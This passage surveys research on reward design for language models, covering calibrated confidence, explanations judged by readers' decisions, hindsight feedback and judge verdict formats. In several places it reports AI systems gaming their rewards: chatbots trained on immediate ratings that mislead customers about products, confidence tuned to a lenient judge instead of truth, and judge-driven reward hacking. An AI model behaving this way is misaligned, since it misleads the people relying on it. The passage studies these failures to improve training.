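If a model could always find its best answer and exactly estimate its chance of being right, the weights would hardly matter. With any weighting that is positive everywhere and a large enough reward for correctness, the model would maximize its expected total reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance of being right. Real models fall short of this, so the weights affect which mistakes they make.

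Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, compared equal weights with logarithmic ones, leaving out the most extreme thresholds to keep the reward finite. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME competition, equal weights gave better calibration, with an error of 0.032 against 0.075 for logarithmic weights. Logarithmic weights raised the ratio of right to wrong answers more when users withheld answers with confidence below their thresholds. But the two runs also used different training algorithms, so the weights may not account for all of the difference.

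Tan and colleagues tested a range of weightings and found that models tended to be overconfident when low thresholds had relatively more weight, and less confident when high thresholds did. This makes sense, since overconfidence does the most harm to users with high thresholds.

One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The same derivation produces this reward if we skip multiplying by 1 − t, so that every user gains 1 from a right answer and a user with a high threshold can lose much more from a wrong one. RLCR counts the driver's gain from a right answer as 0.1 and the reader's as 0.5, although both would get the same evening without sneezing. Tan and colleagues' reward counts the two gains equally, and therefore penalises confident errors more. A wrong answer with 99% confidence gets about −3.6, against −0.98 under RLCR. On one set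 of mathematics problems this reward gave well-calibrated confidence, but on the more difficult set accuracy on the easier problems was 33.1%, compared with 51.1% under RLCR's reward. So even "equal weights" involves a judgement about how much each user's gains and losses count, and a reward based on a fairer judgement may be harder to train on.

A designer who knew that all the users were coach drivers might put all the weight on thresholds above 0.8. The model would then earn the same reward for stating 30% as for stating 70%, because no driver would act on either. This would be a problem only if somebody with a lower threshold used the model.

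### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A user could state a confidence threshold and let the model decide whether to answer, instead of reading its stated confidence. Wu and colleagues tried to train a single model to do this by giving it a random threshold with each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. The share of questions it refused hardly changed with the threshold.

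*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose that of 16 replies to a question, 12 abstain and 4 are wrong. A wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at 0.9. After the division, the advantages are the same at both thresholds, about −1.73 for each wrong answer and +0.58 for each abstention, so the model cannot learn from them that errors matter more at 0.9. Without the division, the advantage of a wrong answer is −0.75 at 0.5 and −6.75 at 0.9. Only groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of this information after the division, and such groups were rare in training.

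Once the division is removed, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. He et al. gradually scaled the rewards down to 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the same amounts as in the derivation above. When they started with the small rewards, the model failed to distinguish the thresholds.

As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their four-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. This is the single adjustable model that Kalai and colleagues had hoped for, although 81% is too low for a user who asked for 90%. The model met every threshold tested on two sets of mathematics problems, but on a benchmark of obscure facts its accuracy fell short by an average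 of 38 percentage points.

He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR, using a program that withheld RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the threshold. They measured the average gain to users with thresholds from 0 to 0.9, in the rescaled units used above.

| Model size | RLVR | RLCR | Threshold in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.167 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
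| 30 billion parameters | 0.195 | 0.236 | 0.261 |

Both methods were clearly better for these users than RLVR, and neither was consistently better than the other. On the obscure facts, all three methods had a negative average at both sizes, so users would have done better to ignore the models. An advantage of stated confidence is that people with different thresholds can use the same answer. But RLCR's model stated confidence only in steps of 0.1, so users with thresholds of 0.91 and 0.99 would have accepted the same answers.

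A designer can also reward abstaining instead of penalising errors. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each and doubling gives 1, 0 and −1, so this is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. It suits users, like the reader, for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good. At best, this reward taught the model whether an answer was more or less than 50% likely to be right. When they later required the model to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31.

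### Confidence in yes-or-no decisions

Some systems choose from a short list of options, such as whether a message is safe or unsafe. The software can then read the model's confidence from the probability the model gives the chosen word, as RLME does with an evaluator's "yes". Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that this probability is a poor guide to whether the choice is right if the model has reasoned first. In at least 94% of the outputs they sampled before training, the chosen option had a probability above 99%, whether or not it was right.

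To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1, so its final word seems only to repeat the conclusion of the reasoning. RLME's evaluators reply without reasoning, so their probabilities may still reflect some doubt. But a judge that reasons before its verdict might give nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1, and RLME's reward would then lose much of its advantage over counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

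Yaldiz and colleagues added a second training signal that applied only to the final word. It pushed the probability of the chosen option towards 1 after a right decision, and pushed the probabilities towards an even split between the options after a wrong one. For an eight-billion-parameter model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, calibration error fell from 10.7 to 7.1 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 88%. Ordinary training on the correct labels, without reasoning, gave an error of 3.9 points and nearly the same accuracy.

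One reason for the remaining overconfidence may be that this signal is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose there are two options and the model's choice is right 80% of the time. The signal pulls the stated probability towards 1 in 80% of cases and towards 0.5 in the other 20%, so the best value to state is 0.9, not 0.8. A user who acts only when the stated probability is above 0.85 would then act when she shouldn't.

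### What a confidence does not cover

A stated confidence refers only to the event that the reward scored. For HotpotQA, this event was an exact match between the answer and the reference. If the reference is "United States" and the model might write "America", an honest confidence has to allow for the mismatch, even though no user would care about it. The opposite problem, in which wrong answers are accepted, is more serious when a judge replaces the answer key. If the judge says yes to 95% of wrong answers that include firm assurances, a model that writes such answers gets the highest reward by stating 95% confidence. Its confidence then accurately predicts the judge's verdict but does not show whether the answer is true. Tan and colleagues mention a milder version, in which errors in checking the answers affect the confidence that the model learns to state.

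The stated confidence also doesn't cover anything that correctness leaves out, such as an interaction with another medicine that the chatbot never mentions. Wu and colleagues addressed part of this by training a model to state a separate confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. This can flag doubts about claims the model makes, but not omissions.

Calibration is also an average over a particular set of questions. Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics model, without further training, on obscure factual questions, and it answered 5.8% of them correctly. Its calibration error there was 0.46, much better than the 0.82 before training but still large enough to mislead users. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on every dataset, so it looked well calibrated by luck on one where about 90% of its answers were right. A user cannot tell whether their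 question resembles those on which the stated confidence was accurate.

The derivation also assumes that users know their thresholds and act on them. A driver who reads "80%" as "almost certainly" will swallow the tablet instead of ringing the pharmacist, and so will one who never looks at the number. The model's reward is the same whatever the driver does, because it depends only on what the imaginary users would do with the number.

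Finally, few groups of users are likely to have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. Under RLCR, raising an honest answer's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.28 to the average reward, although this doesn't help a coach driver. A company whose customers are all coach drivers would need different weights, and to set them it would first have to find out what its customers stand to lose.

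## Rewards computed from what the reader does

Real readers may skim, misunderstand or distrust an answer, unlike the imaginary users behind RLCR's reward. A designer who wants the reward to reflect this has to find out how people respond to different answers. The easiest way is to ask them which answer they like best, but people do not always prefer the answer that helps them decide well.

### Preferred explanations and useful ones

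Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI system recommended and explained an answer for each plate, and its answer was wrong for a quarter of them. For half of the plates, the explanation listed the main ingredients the system had recognised. For the other half, it showed four photographs of plates the system had classed as similar.

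Of the 65 people who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the system that listed ingredients and 68% found it more helpful. Overall accuracy was about the same with both, but when the recommendation was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the list. In one case the system had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs made the mistake fairly easy to see. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people accepted the recommendation.

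A reward based on people's preferences would therefore have favoured the explanation that made errors harder to catch. The preference also depended on the task. When other participants had to predict the system's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the photographs. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, but the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

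### Rewarding the right decision

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, used a method they call HD-RL to train a model to write explanations that lead readers to the right decision. Readers had to decide whether a person or an AI system had written a short social-media post. The model's explanation was a list of two to six hints, each a feature of the writing to look for. It did not include a verdict, because the researchers worried that readers would adopt it without examining the post.

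The objective is the expected utility of the reader's action:

J = E[U(a, y)]

- y is the true source of the post, AI or human.
- a is the reader's decision after seeing the post and the hints.
- U is the utility of that decision, which is 1 if a matches y and 0 if it does not.
- E is the average over posts, over the hints that the model might write and over readers.

With this utility, J is the share of decisions that readers get right. A designer could also set U to count some errors as worse than others. For example, a teacher deciding whether to accuse a pupil of using a chatbot should probably treat a false accusation as worse than a missed case.

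Training requires a score for every new set of hints, and real readers cannot supply thousands of decisions while the training software waits. HD-RL uses a simulated reader instead, which estimates q, the probability that a person who sees the post and the hints will decide correctly. The reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

If q is 0.5, the reward is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If q is 0.9, it is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. The lower limit of −5 applies only when q is below about 0.0025, and it stops one extreme estimate from dominating a group. The objective also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model and another for length. Adding 100 word fragments lowers the total by 0.1, about as much as raising q from 0.5 to 0.55 would add.

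Apart from the constant and the limit, this reward has the same form as RLME's with one evaluator and one question. But here q is the probability that a reader goes on to do the right thing, rather than the probability that an evaluator says yes. Hints that are accurate but confusing could earn a high reward under RLME and a low one under HD-RL.

### Building a simulated reader

Shu and colleagues collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. For each one, they had the OpenAI model GPT-5.4 write a summary and then turn the summary into a new post of about the same length. They used 60% of the resulting posts to build the simulated reader. Three frontier models wrote hints for these posts, and the researchers kept the two most different sets of hints for each post.

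Over four months, 2,452 volunteers on a public research website made 21,263 decisions about whether humans or AI had written 2,712 posts, and learned the correct answer after each decision. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human-written posts but only 41.2% of the AI-written ones.

The wording of the hints may partly explain this. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could point to the neat balance of that phrase, which suggests an AI author, or to its informal emotion, which suggests a person. The frontier models often pointed to informality, whether a person or an AI had written the post. On AI-written posts, readers were right 65.3% of the time when the vocabulary of the hints suggested AI, and 37.3% when it suggested a human. This is only a correlation, since some posts may both look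 more human and invite hints that suggest a human.

To build the simulated reader, the researchers fed each post and its hints to a frozen copy of the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.6 and recorded the 5,120 numbers that represent its internal state at the last layer. They trained five small networks to estimate from these numbers the probability that a person would answer "AI", and the simulated reader averages the five estimates. q is this average for an AI-written post and one minus the average for a human-written post. Computing the reward therefore still requires the true label of every training post.

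On posts it had not seen, the simulated reader predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. A version that saw only the posts predicted 60.8%, so the hints affected what people decided. Shu and colleagues put the highest possible accuracy at 72.9%, which is how often readers agreed with the majority decision for the same post and hints. This ceiling is hard to interpret because each majority came from only about four people, and four coin tosses match their own majority 69% of the time on average. If readers agreed only slightly more often than chance, 71.0% on new posts is surprisingly high. The researchers have released their data, so others can check this.

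The researchers used another 25% of the posts for reinforcement learning. Qwen 3.6 wrote eight sets of hints for each post, the simulated reader scored them, and GRPO made the higher-scoring sets more likely.

### The test with real readers

The researchers kept the last 15% of the posts for a randomized experiment, in which 693 people made 7,455 decisions. Each person saw hints from only one of four models, all trained from the same Qwen 3.6 model. The first was trained with HD-RL. The second was trained with the same kind of reward, but its simulated reader had learned from 21,263 decisions by Qwen 3.6 instead of people. The third was trained to write hints followed by its own verdict, with a reward of +1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. The fourth was trained on an AI judge's preferences between pairs of explanations.

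The table gives the readers' estimated accuracy, adjusted for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the readers.

| Source of the model's reward | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by people (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Decisions by a language model | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correctness of the model's own verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An AI judge's preferences | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

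The 95% interval for HD-RL (60.4% to 66.8%) does not overlap with the intervals for the second row (50.9% to 59.2%) or the fourth row (47.5% to 54.5%). The difference between HD-RL and the correctness reward is also statistically significant.

The correctness reward produced a model that classified 85.7% of test posts correctly, but people who read its hints were right only 54.6% of the time. This is a use mismatch, because the reward was accurate about the model's verdict but did not depend on whether the hints helped a reader. The AI judge's preferences were even worse, probably because the judge chose hints that suggested a human author for 83.6% of the AI-written posts.

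Given the 85.7% figure, a reader who simply followed the correctness-trained model's verdicts would have been right far more often than the readers of HD-RL's hints, but the experiment did not compare hints with an openly stated verdict. The hints may have worked partly as disguised verdicts. If readers lean towards whatever the hints imply, the model can raise its reward by working out whether a person or an AI wrote the post and choosing words that suggest that answer. People would then decide better without learning to recognise AI writing, and a model trained with a different reward could use the same influence to mislead them.

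The results also call for caution because the study is a preprint about one task, its volunteers chose to visit the website, and it had no group that read the posts without hints. Group sizes ranged from 119 people for the correctness reward to 230 for HD-RL, a difference that random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce. The odds may have been unequal, which would do no harm, or people may have dropped out of some groups more than others, which could bias the comparison.

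A more basic limit is that this method needs true labels. To train a chatbot this way for coach drivers, a designer would need to know which tablets cause drowsiness and have thousands of decisions by drivers who had read different replies.

### Why simulated people were misleading

Using a language model's decisions instead of people's would avoid most of the expense, but in this experiment most of the benefit was lost too. Qwen 3.6 identified the source of the posts with 76.4% accuracy, while people given the same posts and hints were near chance. Shu and colleagues think the model could already recognise AI writing, so its decisions were of little use for finding which hints help someone who can't.

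Suppose the model recognises a certain AI-written post 95% of the time with vague hints and 97% with good ones, while people recognise it 40% and 65% of the time. The rewards are 0.95 and 0.97 with the model as reader, and 0.08 and 0.57 with people as readers. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would stretch the small difference to the size of the large one. It would also stretch any errors in the estimates, and an error of one or two points could easily reverse the ranking.

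The simulated reader in this version predicted the language model's decisions much more accurately than HD-RL's simulated reader predicted people's, but people's decisions were the ones it needed to predict.

A better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The published prompt includes an instruction to judge whether AI or a human wrote the text, but none to answer as an ordinary reader would. GPT-4o mini predicted people's ratings well in Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, but those were about blankets and iced tea, subjects on which language models have about as much information as people do. Simulating a reader is riskier when the model has information that the reader lacks, which is often the case when someone asks a question.

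### Scoring what readers come to believe

An earlier method scores a reader's beliefs instead of a decision. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, considered rewarding a model for the results of its users' decisions, but it is difficult to trace what someone learned from a text through to a later decision and its consequences. They scored forecasts instead. A reader sees a paragraph z, then a related question x, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The reward is

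r = log f(y | x, z)

where f(y | x, z) is the probability that the reader gives to the true answer y.

Suppose a paragraph claims that the hay-fever tablet does not normally cause drowsiness, and the claim has an 80% chance of being right. If the paragraph mentions the 80% and the reader adopts it, the reward is −0.22 when the claim is right and −1.61 when it is wrong, an average of −0.50. If the paragraph leaves out the doubt and the reader ends up 99% sure, the rewards are −0.01 and −4.61, an average of −0.93, so the average reward is higher when the paragraph states the doubt.

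RLCR would also reward admitting the doubt, but it scores the number the model writes, while the forecast reward scores the number the reader arrives at. If readers took "80%" to mean "almost certainly", a model trained on their forecasts would lose reward until it used clearer wording. The forecast reward also gives a model no reason to make the deliberate mistakes that the logarithmic score can encourage in RLCR's setting. A false claim stated with no confidence earns little reward because it leaves the reader ignorant of the true answer.

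Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They first had a base version of the model write many paragraphs on each topic, and another model merged these into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in the claims that appeared more often. They trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs, then improved it further with reinforcement learning, using trivia questions with known answers and a small simulated reader trained on a language model's forecasts.

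For comparison, the researchers rewarded another version of Llama for paragraphs that gave the correct answer. When real people read the paragraphs, the forecast reward made their forecasts much better calibrated, with similar or better accuracy. In tests with simulated readers, the improvement in calibration carried over to questions about science and medicine. The model trained with the forecast reward also learned to express doubts throughout a text. In a biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, it stated 75% confidence in one claim about his employers and 50% in another.

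A simulated reader trained on a language model's forecasts worked here, although a similar shortcut failed for Shu and colleagues, probably because its task was easier. Finding a claim and its stated confidence in a paragraph takes little expertise. The researchers also told all readers, human and simulated, to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so people and models worked from the same information. Outside an experiment, people do use what they know, and a simulated reader would have to account for that.

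### Rewarding information that adds to a recommendation

A reader who already has advice needs what that advice missed. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to supply it. In one example, a doctor has a radiologist's written report and a computer program's estimate based on the patient's chest X-ray. The model reads both and lists findings from the report that should change the decision.

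The reward uses the same idea as van Rooy's value of an answer. It is the result of the best decision given the recommendation and the findings, minus the result of the best decision given the recommendation alone. Suppose a right diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the program puts the chance of a heart problem at 40%. The best guess from this estimate alone is that there is no problem. Suppose also that 70% of past patients with this estimate and an enlarged heart had a heart problem. If the report mentions an enlarged heart, pointing this out changes the best guess to a heart problem. The reward is then 1 if the patient has a heart problem and −1 if not. A finding that doesn't change the best guess earns 0.

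In training, the software divides the improvement by the largest improvement the report allows. A finding that is not in the report earns nothing. If nothing in the report would improve the decision, the model gets the full reward of 1 for listing no findings.

Whereas HD-RL depends on how people behave, this reward assumes a decision-maker who knows exactly how often each combination of findings occurs with each outcome. The designer therefore needs records of outcomes but not of human decisions. Whether real readers benefit is a separate question, which Guo and colleagues tested with 232 people.

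Each person judged whether each of 28 conversations between people and chatbots was toxic. Everyone saw how one demographic group of raters had judged each conversation. An answer was correct if it matched the majority judgement of all raters. The table shows accuracy with different kinds of additional help.

| Additional help | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0% to 53.9% |
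| Findings chosen without regard to the existing judgement | 48.0% | 44.0% to 51.9% |
| Direct prediction of the right answer | 48.2% | 43.8% to 52.3% |
| Findings from ComplLLM | 60.9% | 56.7% to 65.1% |

The direct prediction held the most information in theory but did not help. People may not have trusted it, or may not have known what to do when it conflicted with their existing judgement. Showing HD-RL's readers a plain verdict might therefore have helped them less than the verdict's accuracy suggests. The result also shows that what people do with an answer can be far from the best possible use of it.

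Two doctors who examined six of the medical cases mostly agreed with the findings, though one noticed that the model had missed a patient's history of heart problems. The method also ignores findings that appear too rarely for it to estimate their effect reliably, which for the coach driver could include an unusual interaction with another medicine. The findings are useful only alongside the recommendation they were designed to supplement, so a designer may have to retrain the model when the program that reads the X-rays changes.

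### Asking for feedback after the consequences

People often rate an answer before they know the result of relying on it. If a chatbot assures a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer will probably be pleased with the conversation, then disappointed when the television arrives without it. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that immediate ratings partly measure the customer's prediction of the result, which the chatbot can influence. Training on these ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making customers expect a better result than they will get.

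Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the user decides to do and what happens as a result, and an evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome. If, in the simulation, the coach driver takes the tablet because of a false reassurance and dozes off, the rating will be low, however reassuring the reply was.

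The chatbot's claims should affect the simulated outcome only through what the user does. This matters more than making the simulation perfectly accurate. If the simulator overestimates how many people like a certain television, the rating will be somewhat wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its rating by telling the customer that the screen is sharper than it is. A designer can prevent the claims from affecting the outcome directly by leaving the conversation out of the prompt when the language model simulates the outcome of an action.

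Liang and colleagues also calculate how many steps the simulation needs. Let γ be the weight of each step relative to the one before, and R the range of possible results at each step. Stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two chatbots by at most γᴺ⁺¹R/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps, which is too large to be much use, and 0.05 after 50. A simulation can easily cover the whole of a drowsy evening, but it might have to be very long to evaluate advice about a career.

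They tested the method on chatbots that advise people about products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the user chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of each option, but the user had to ask about the features. Choosing nothing had a utility of 0, and choosing an option that did not meet the user's requirement had a utility of −1. Otherwise, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price of the one chosen. For example, a customer who pays $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,200 gets a utility of 0.8.

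A large language model played the users and gave the feedback in training. With immediate feedback, the ratings of one product-advice chatbot rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was only 0.41, but the utility was +0.18. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model that the chatbot was built on, the utility was still +0.12.

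Two hundred people then shopped with one of two chatbots, in ten scenarios. They rated the chatbot after choosing a product, learned whether the product met their requirement, and then rated the chatbot again.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
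| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a designer relying on them would have had no reason to choose one chatbot over the other. Yet the chatbot trained on immediate feedback left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. The study used only ten scenarios, with replies written in advance, but the hindsight chatbot did consistently better across them.

The purchases were imaginary, and the simulation had access to every product's true features, so hindsight here depends on known facts, much as HD-RL depends on true labels. Hindsight may also miss some mistakes, because people who bought nothing got no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no television meets her requirement, she goes home without one and may never discover the error. A false warning to the coach driver could go unnoticed in the same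 way.

### Rewarding a reply for the rest of the conversation

Sometimes the most useful reply is a question. If somebody asks about the hay-fever tablet, the chatbot could ask whether they are driving tonight. An evaluator asked "Is the answer correct?" would likely give this reply a low probability of "yes", because it contains no answer.

Suppose that half of the people who ask are readers at home and half are coach drivers, and that the chatbot's reassurance has an 80% chance of being right. If the chatbot confidently reassures everyone straight away and they all act on it, the value is +0.6 for each reader and −1.0 for each driver, an average of −0.2. If it first asks which group the person belongs to, it can reassure the readers, for +0.6, and send the drivers to the pharmacist, for 0, which averages +0.3. Subtracting 0.05 per person for the time the extra question takes still leaves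 +0.25. But the benefit only appears later in the conversation, so a reward based on the first reply alone will not include it.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply credit for what follows. Their software continues the conversation several times with a simulated user and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

reward for a reply = E[task score + interactivity score − min(λ × length, 1)]

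The task score measures how close the final result is to what the user wanted, for example whether the finished program passes its tests. A judge model provides the interactivity score, between 0 and 1. The last term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. To limit computation, the software looks only a few turns ahead.

Unlike RLHS, which computes rewards from what the user does after the conversation, CollabLLM computes them from how the conversation itself turns out. It is therefore better suited to tasks whose product is finished by the end of the conversation, such as a document. It would not detect a false claim about a television unless the task score accounted for whether the claim was true.

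The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and compared it with the same model simply instructed to ask clarifying questions. In conversations with simulated users, accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose modestly, from 12.5% to 16.5%, as did the share of programs that passed their tests, from 11.0% to 13.0%. The judged interactivity of conversations about documents rose much more, from 0.62 to 0.92, but the reward had included a score of this kind, so the increase is weak evidence that users were better off. In the document task, looking further ahead in the conversation generally worked better than applying the same measures to the immediate reply alone.

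The simulated user was another language model, GPT-4o mini, instructed to behave like a person with a particular goal. Shu and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such stand-ins, so the test with real people matters more. Wu, Galley and colleagues studied 201 participants who wrote documents with an AI assistant, and found that CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. The satisfaction figure is a little more trustworthy than the shoppers' first ratings, because a writer can read the finished document before rating the assistant, while a shopper can't inspect the television. The time saved is an effect on the users themselves, but it doesn't show whether their documents were any better.

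## Rewarding judges and critics for the use of their verdicts

A verdict can be used to train a model, select among finished answers or guide a revision. Developers usually compare judges by accuracy, which is how often the judges agree with people or stronger models about a fixed set of answers. But an accurate verdict, like a correct answer, may not be what its user needs. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking.

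### Scores instead of true or false

Zhang and colleagues tested how the form of a verdict affects training. Their standard rubric setup marks each criterion true or false, and one variation uses a score from 0 to 10 instead. They trained generators with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on medical or scientific questions, using a judge with either 3 billion or 20 billion parameters. Each generator then answered two sets of test questions, and a much larger model graded the answers against rubrics. This gave 16 comparisons between the two forms of verdict.

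Scores led to better results in 10 of the 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence by itself, since 16 coin tosses produce 10 or more heads 23% of the time. The result for the larger judge is more convincing, because scores did better in seven of its eight comparisons, by an average of 1.1 points out of 100. With the small judge, they did better in only three of eight.

Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same setup. The difference exceeded the standard deviations of both setups in only five comparisons, four of which favoured scores. The largest difference was on a set of research questions, where the 1.7-billion-parameter generator reached 58.9 with scores from the larger judge (standard deviation 1.4) and 55.7 with true-or-false verdicts (0.7).

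A designer who chose the more accurate form of verdict for the larger judge would usually have ended up with a slightly worse generator. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of three stronger models, and the larger judge was less accurate with scores than with true or false in all four of its training setups. The two accuracy figures are not strictly comparable, because a score that is off by one point still earns 90% of the credit, while a wrong true-or-false verdict earns none.

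### Tied rewards

Scores probably help because they distinguish between more answers. Under the earlier criterion, the answer must tell the coach driver to check the leaflet and ring a pharmacist. A true-or-false judge fails both an answer that mentions only the leaflet and one that mentions neither. A judge that gives scores might give the first answer 5 and the second 0.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group of eight answers, of which six have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. Of the 28 pairs of answers in the group, 15 are tied. GRPO would give each of the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47, and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. The generator learns to avoid the worst answer but learns nothing about which of the six is best. If all eight rewards were the same, the generator would learn nothing from the group.

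Scores reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight training setups, and the share of groups with identical rewards in seven. But the researchers' other experiments suggest that ties are only part of the explanation.

### The order of critique and verdict

In the standard setup, the judge writes its critique before its verdict, which gives it a chance to reason. Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the critique after the verdict, leaving out the critique, and asking for true-or-false verdicts on all the criteria in a single call. The table compares each variation with the standard setup, with averages in points out of 100.

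| Variation | Better than the standard setup | Average change, small judge | Average change, larger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 10 of 16 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Critique after the verdict | 12 of 16 | +1.8 | +0.1 |
| No critique | 8 of 16 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| All criteria in one call | 6 of 16 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Putting the critique after the verdict helped in all eight comparisons with the small judge and made almost no difference with the larger one. The biggest gain was on a set of science questions, where the smaller generator's score rose from 30.2 to 34.6, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when the critique comes first, a weak judge writes an inaccurate one and then gives a verdict that agrees with it.

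This explanation may be incomplete. With the small judge, scores were about one point higher on average when it wrote a critique after the verdict than when it wrote none. The text of the critique cannot be responsible, because the verdict comes first. Perhaps having to justify the verdict affects which verdict the judge gives, or the difference is due to the wording of the prompt or chance.

Ties do not explain these results either. In all four of its setups, the small judge produced more ties when the critique came last than when it came first, yet the generators trained with the critique last turned out better. In one setup with the larger judge, leaving out the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69%, and the share of groups with identical rewards from 6% to 39%. The generator lost the signal from more than a third of its groups early in training, but its final scores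 were within 0.2 points of the standard setup's. The extra ties may have been mostly between answers of nearly equal quality, where a finer verdict would have added mostly noise.

Judging all the criteria together takes only one call per answer, but it made the small judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start or middle of the list. The larger judge was less affected, and an average loss of 0.4 points may be acceptable in return for fewer calls.

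The researchers repeated the comparisons with a seven-billion-parameter generator and judge. Scores again did better in three of four comparisons. Putting the critique after the verdict also did better in three of four, but it lowered the result on one medical set from 53.3 to 49.8. Judging the criteria together did better in two of four. These figures are the best results from each run, with no measure of how much they vary, so they add only a little support.

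### How far apart the rewards are

A tie is the extreme case of rewards that are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed the general case mathematically. They define *reward variance* as

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and r̄(x) is the generator's average reward on that prompt. E is the average over the answers the generator might write, so common answers count more than rare ones. The variance is zero if every answer has the same reward.

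They prove that raising the true value of the answers by a given amount takes time at least proportional to Var^(−1/3), where Var is averaged over the training prompts at the start of training. Suppose a generator is equally likely to write any of four answers, and two judges reward them as follows.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Second worst | 0.81 | 0.1 |
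| Second best | 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Best | 0.83 | 0.9 |

Judge A ranks all six pairs correctly, while judge B gets the two worst answers the wrong way round. A is the better judge by the usual measure, but its reward variance is 0.000125, a thousandth of B's 0.125. The cube root of 1,000 is 10, so the minimum training time given by the theorem is ten times as long with A as with B.

Razin and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that training a generator with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This can happen because most of those pairs may not matter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, and a judge scores the best one far above the rest but ranks every other pair backwards. It ranks 0.2% of pairs correctly, but its reward pushes the generator towards the best answer.

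GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not remove the problem, because it magnifies errors along with small differences. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold in experiments with GRPO and similar methods, on models with up to eight billion parameters. RLME has no such division, so its generator will learn slowly when the judge's probabilities are all close together.

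Reward variance depends on the generator as well as the judge. A judge that can tell a sensible medical answer from a dangerous one will give widely varying rewards to a weak generator that writes both. If another generator writes only sensible answers, the same judge may give them all nearly the same reward. Ranking judges by their accuracy on a fixed set of answers cannot account for this.

### Errors that help

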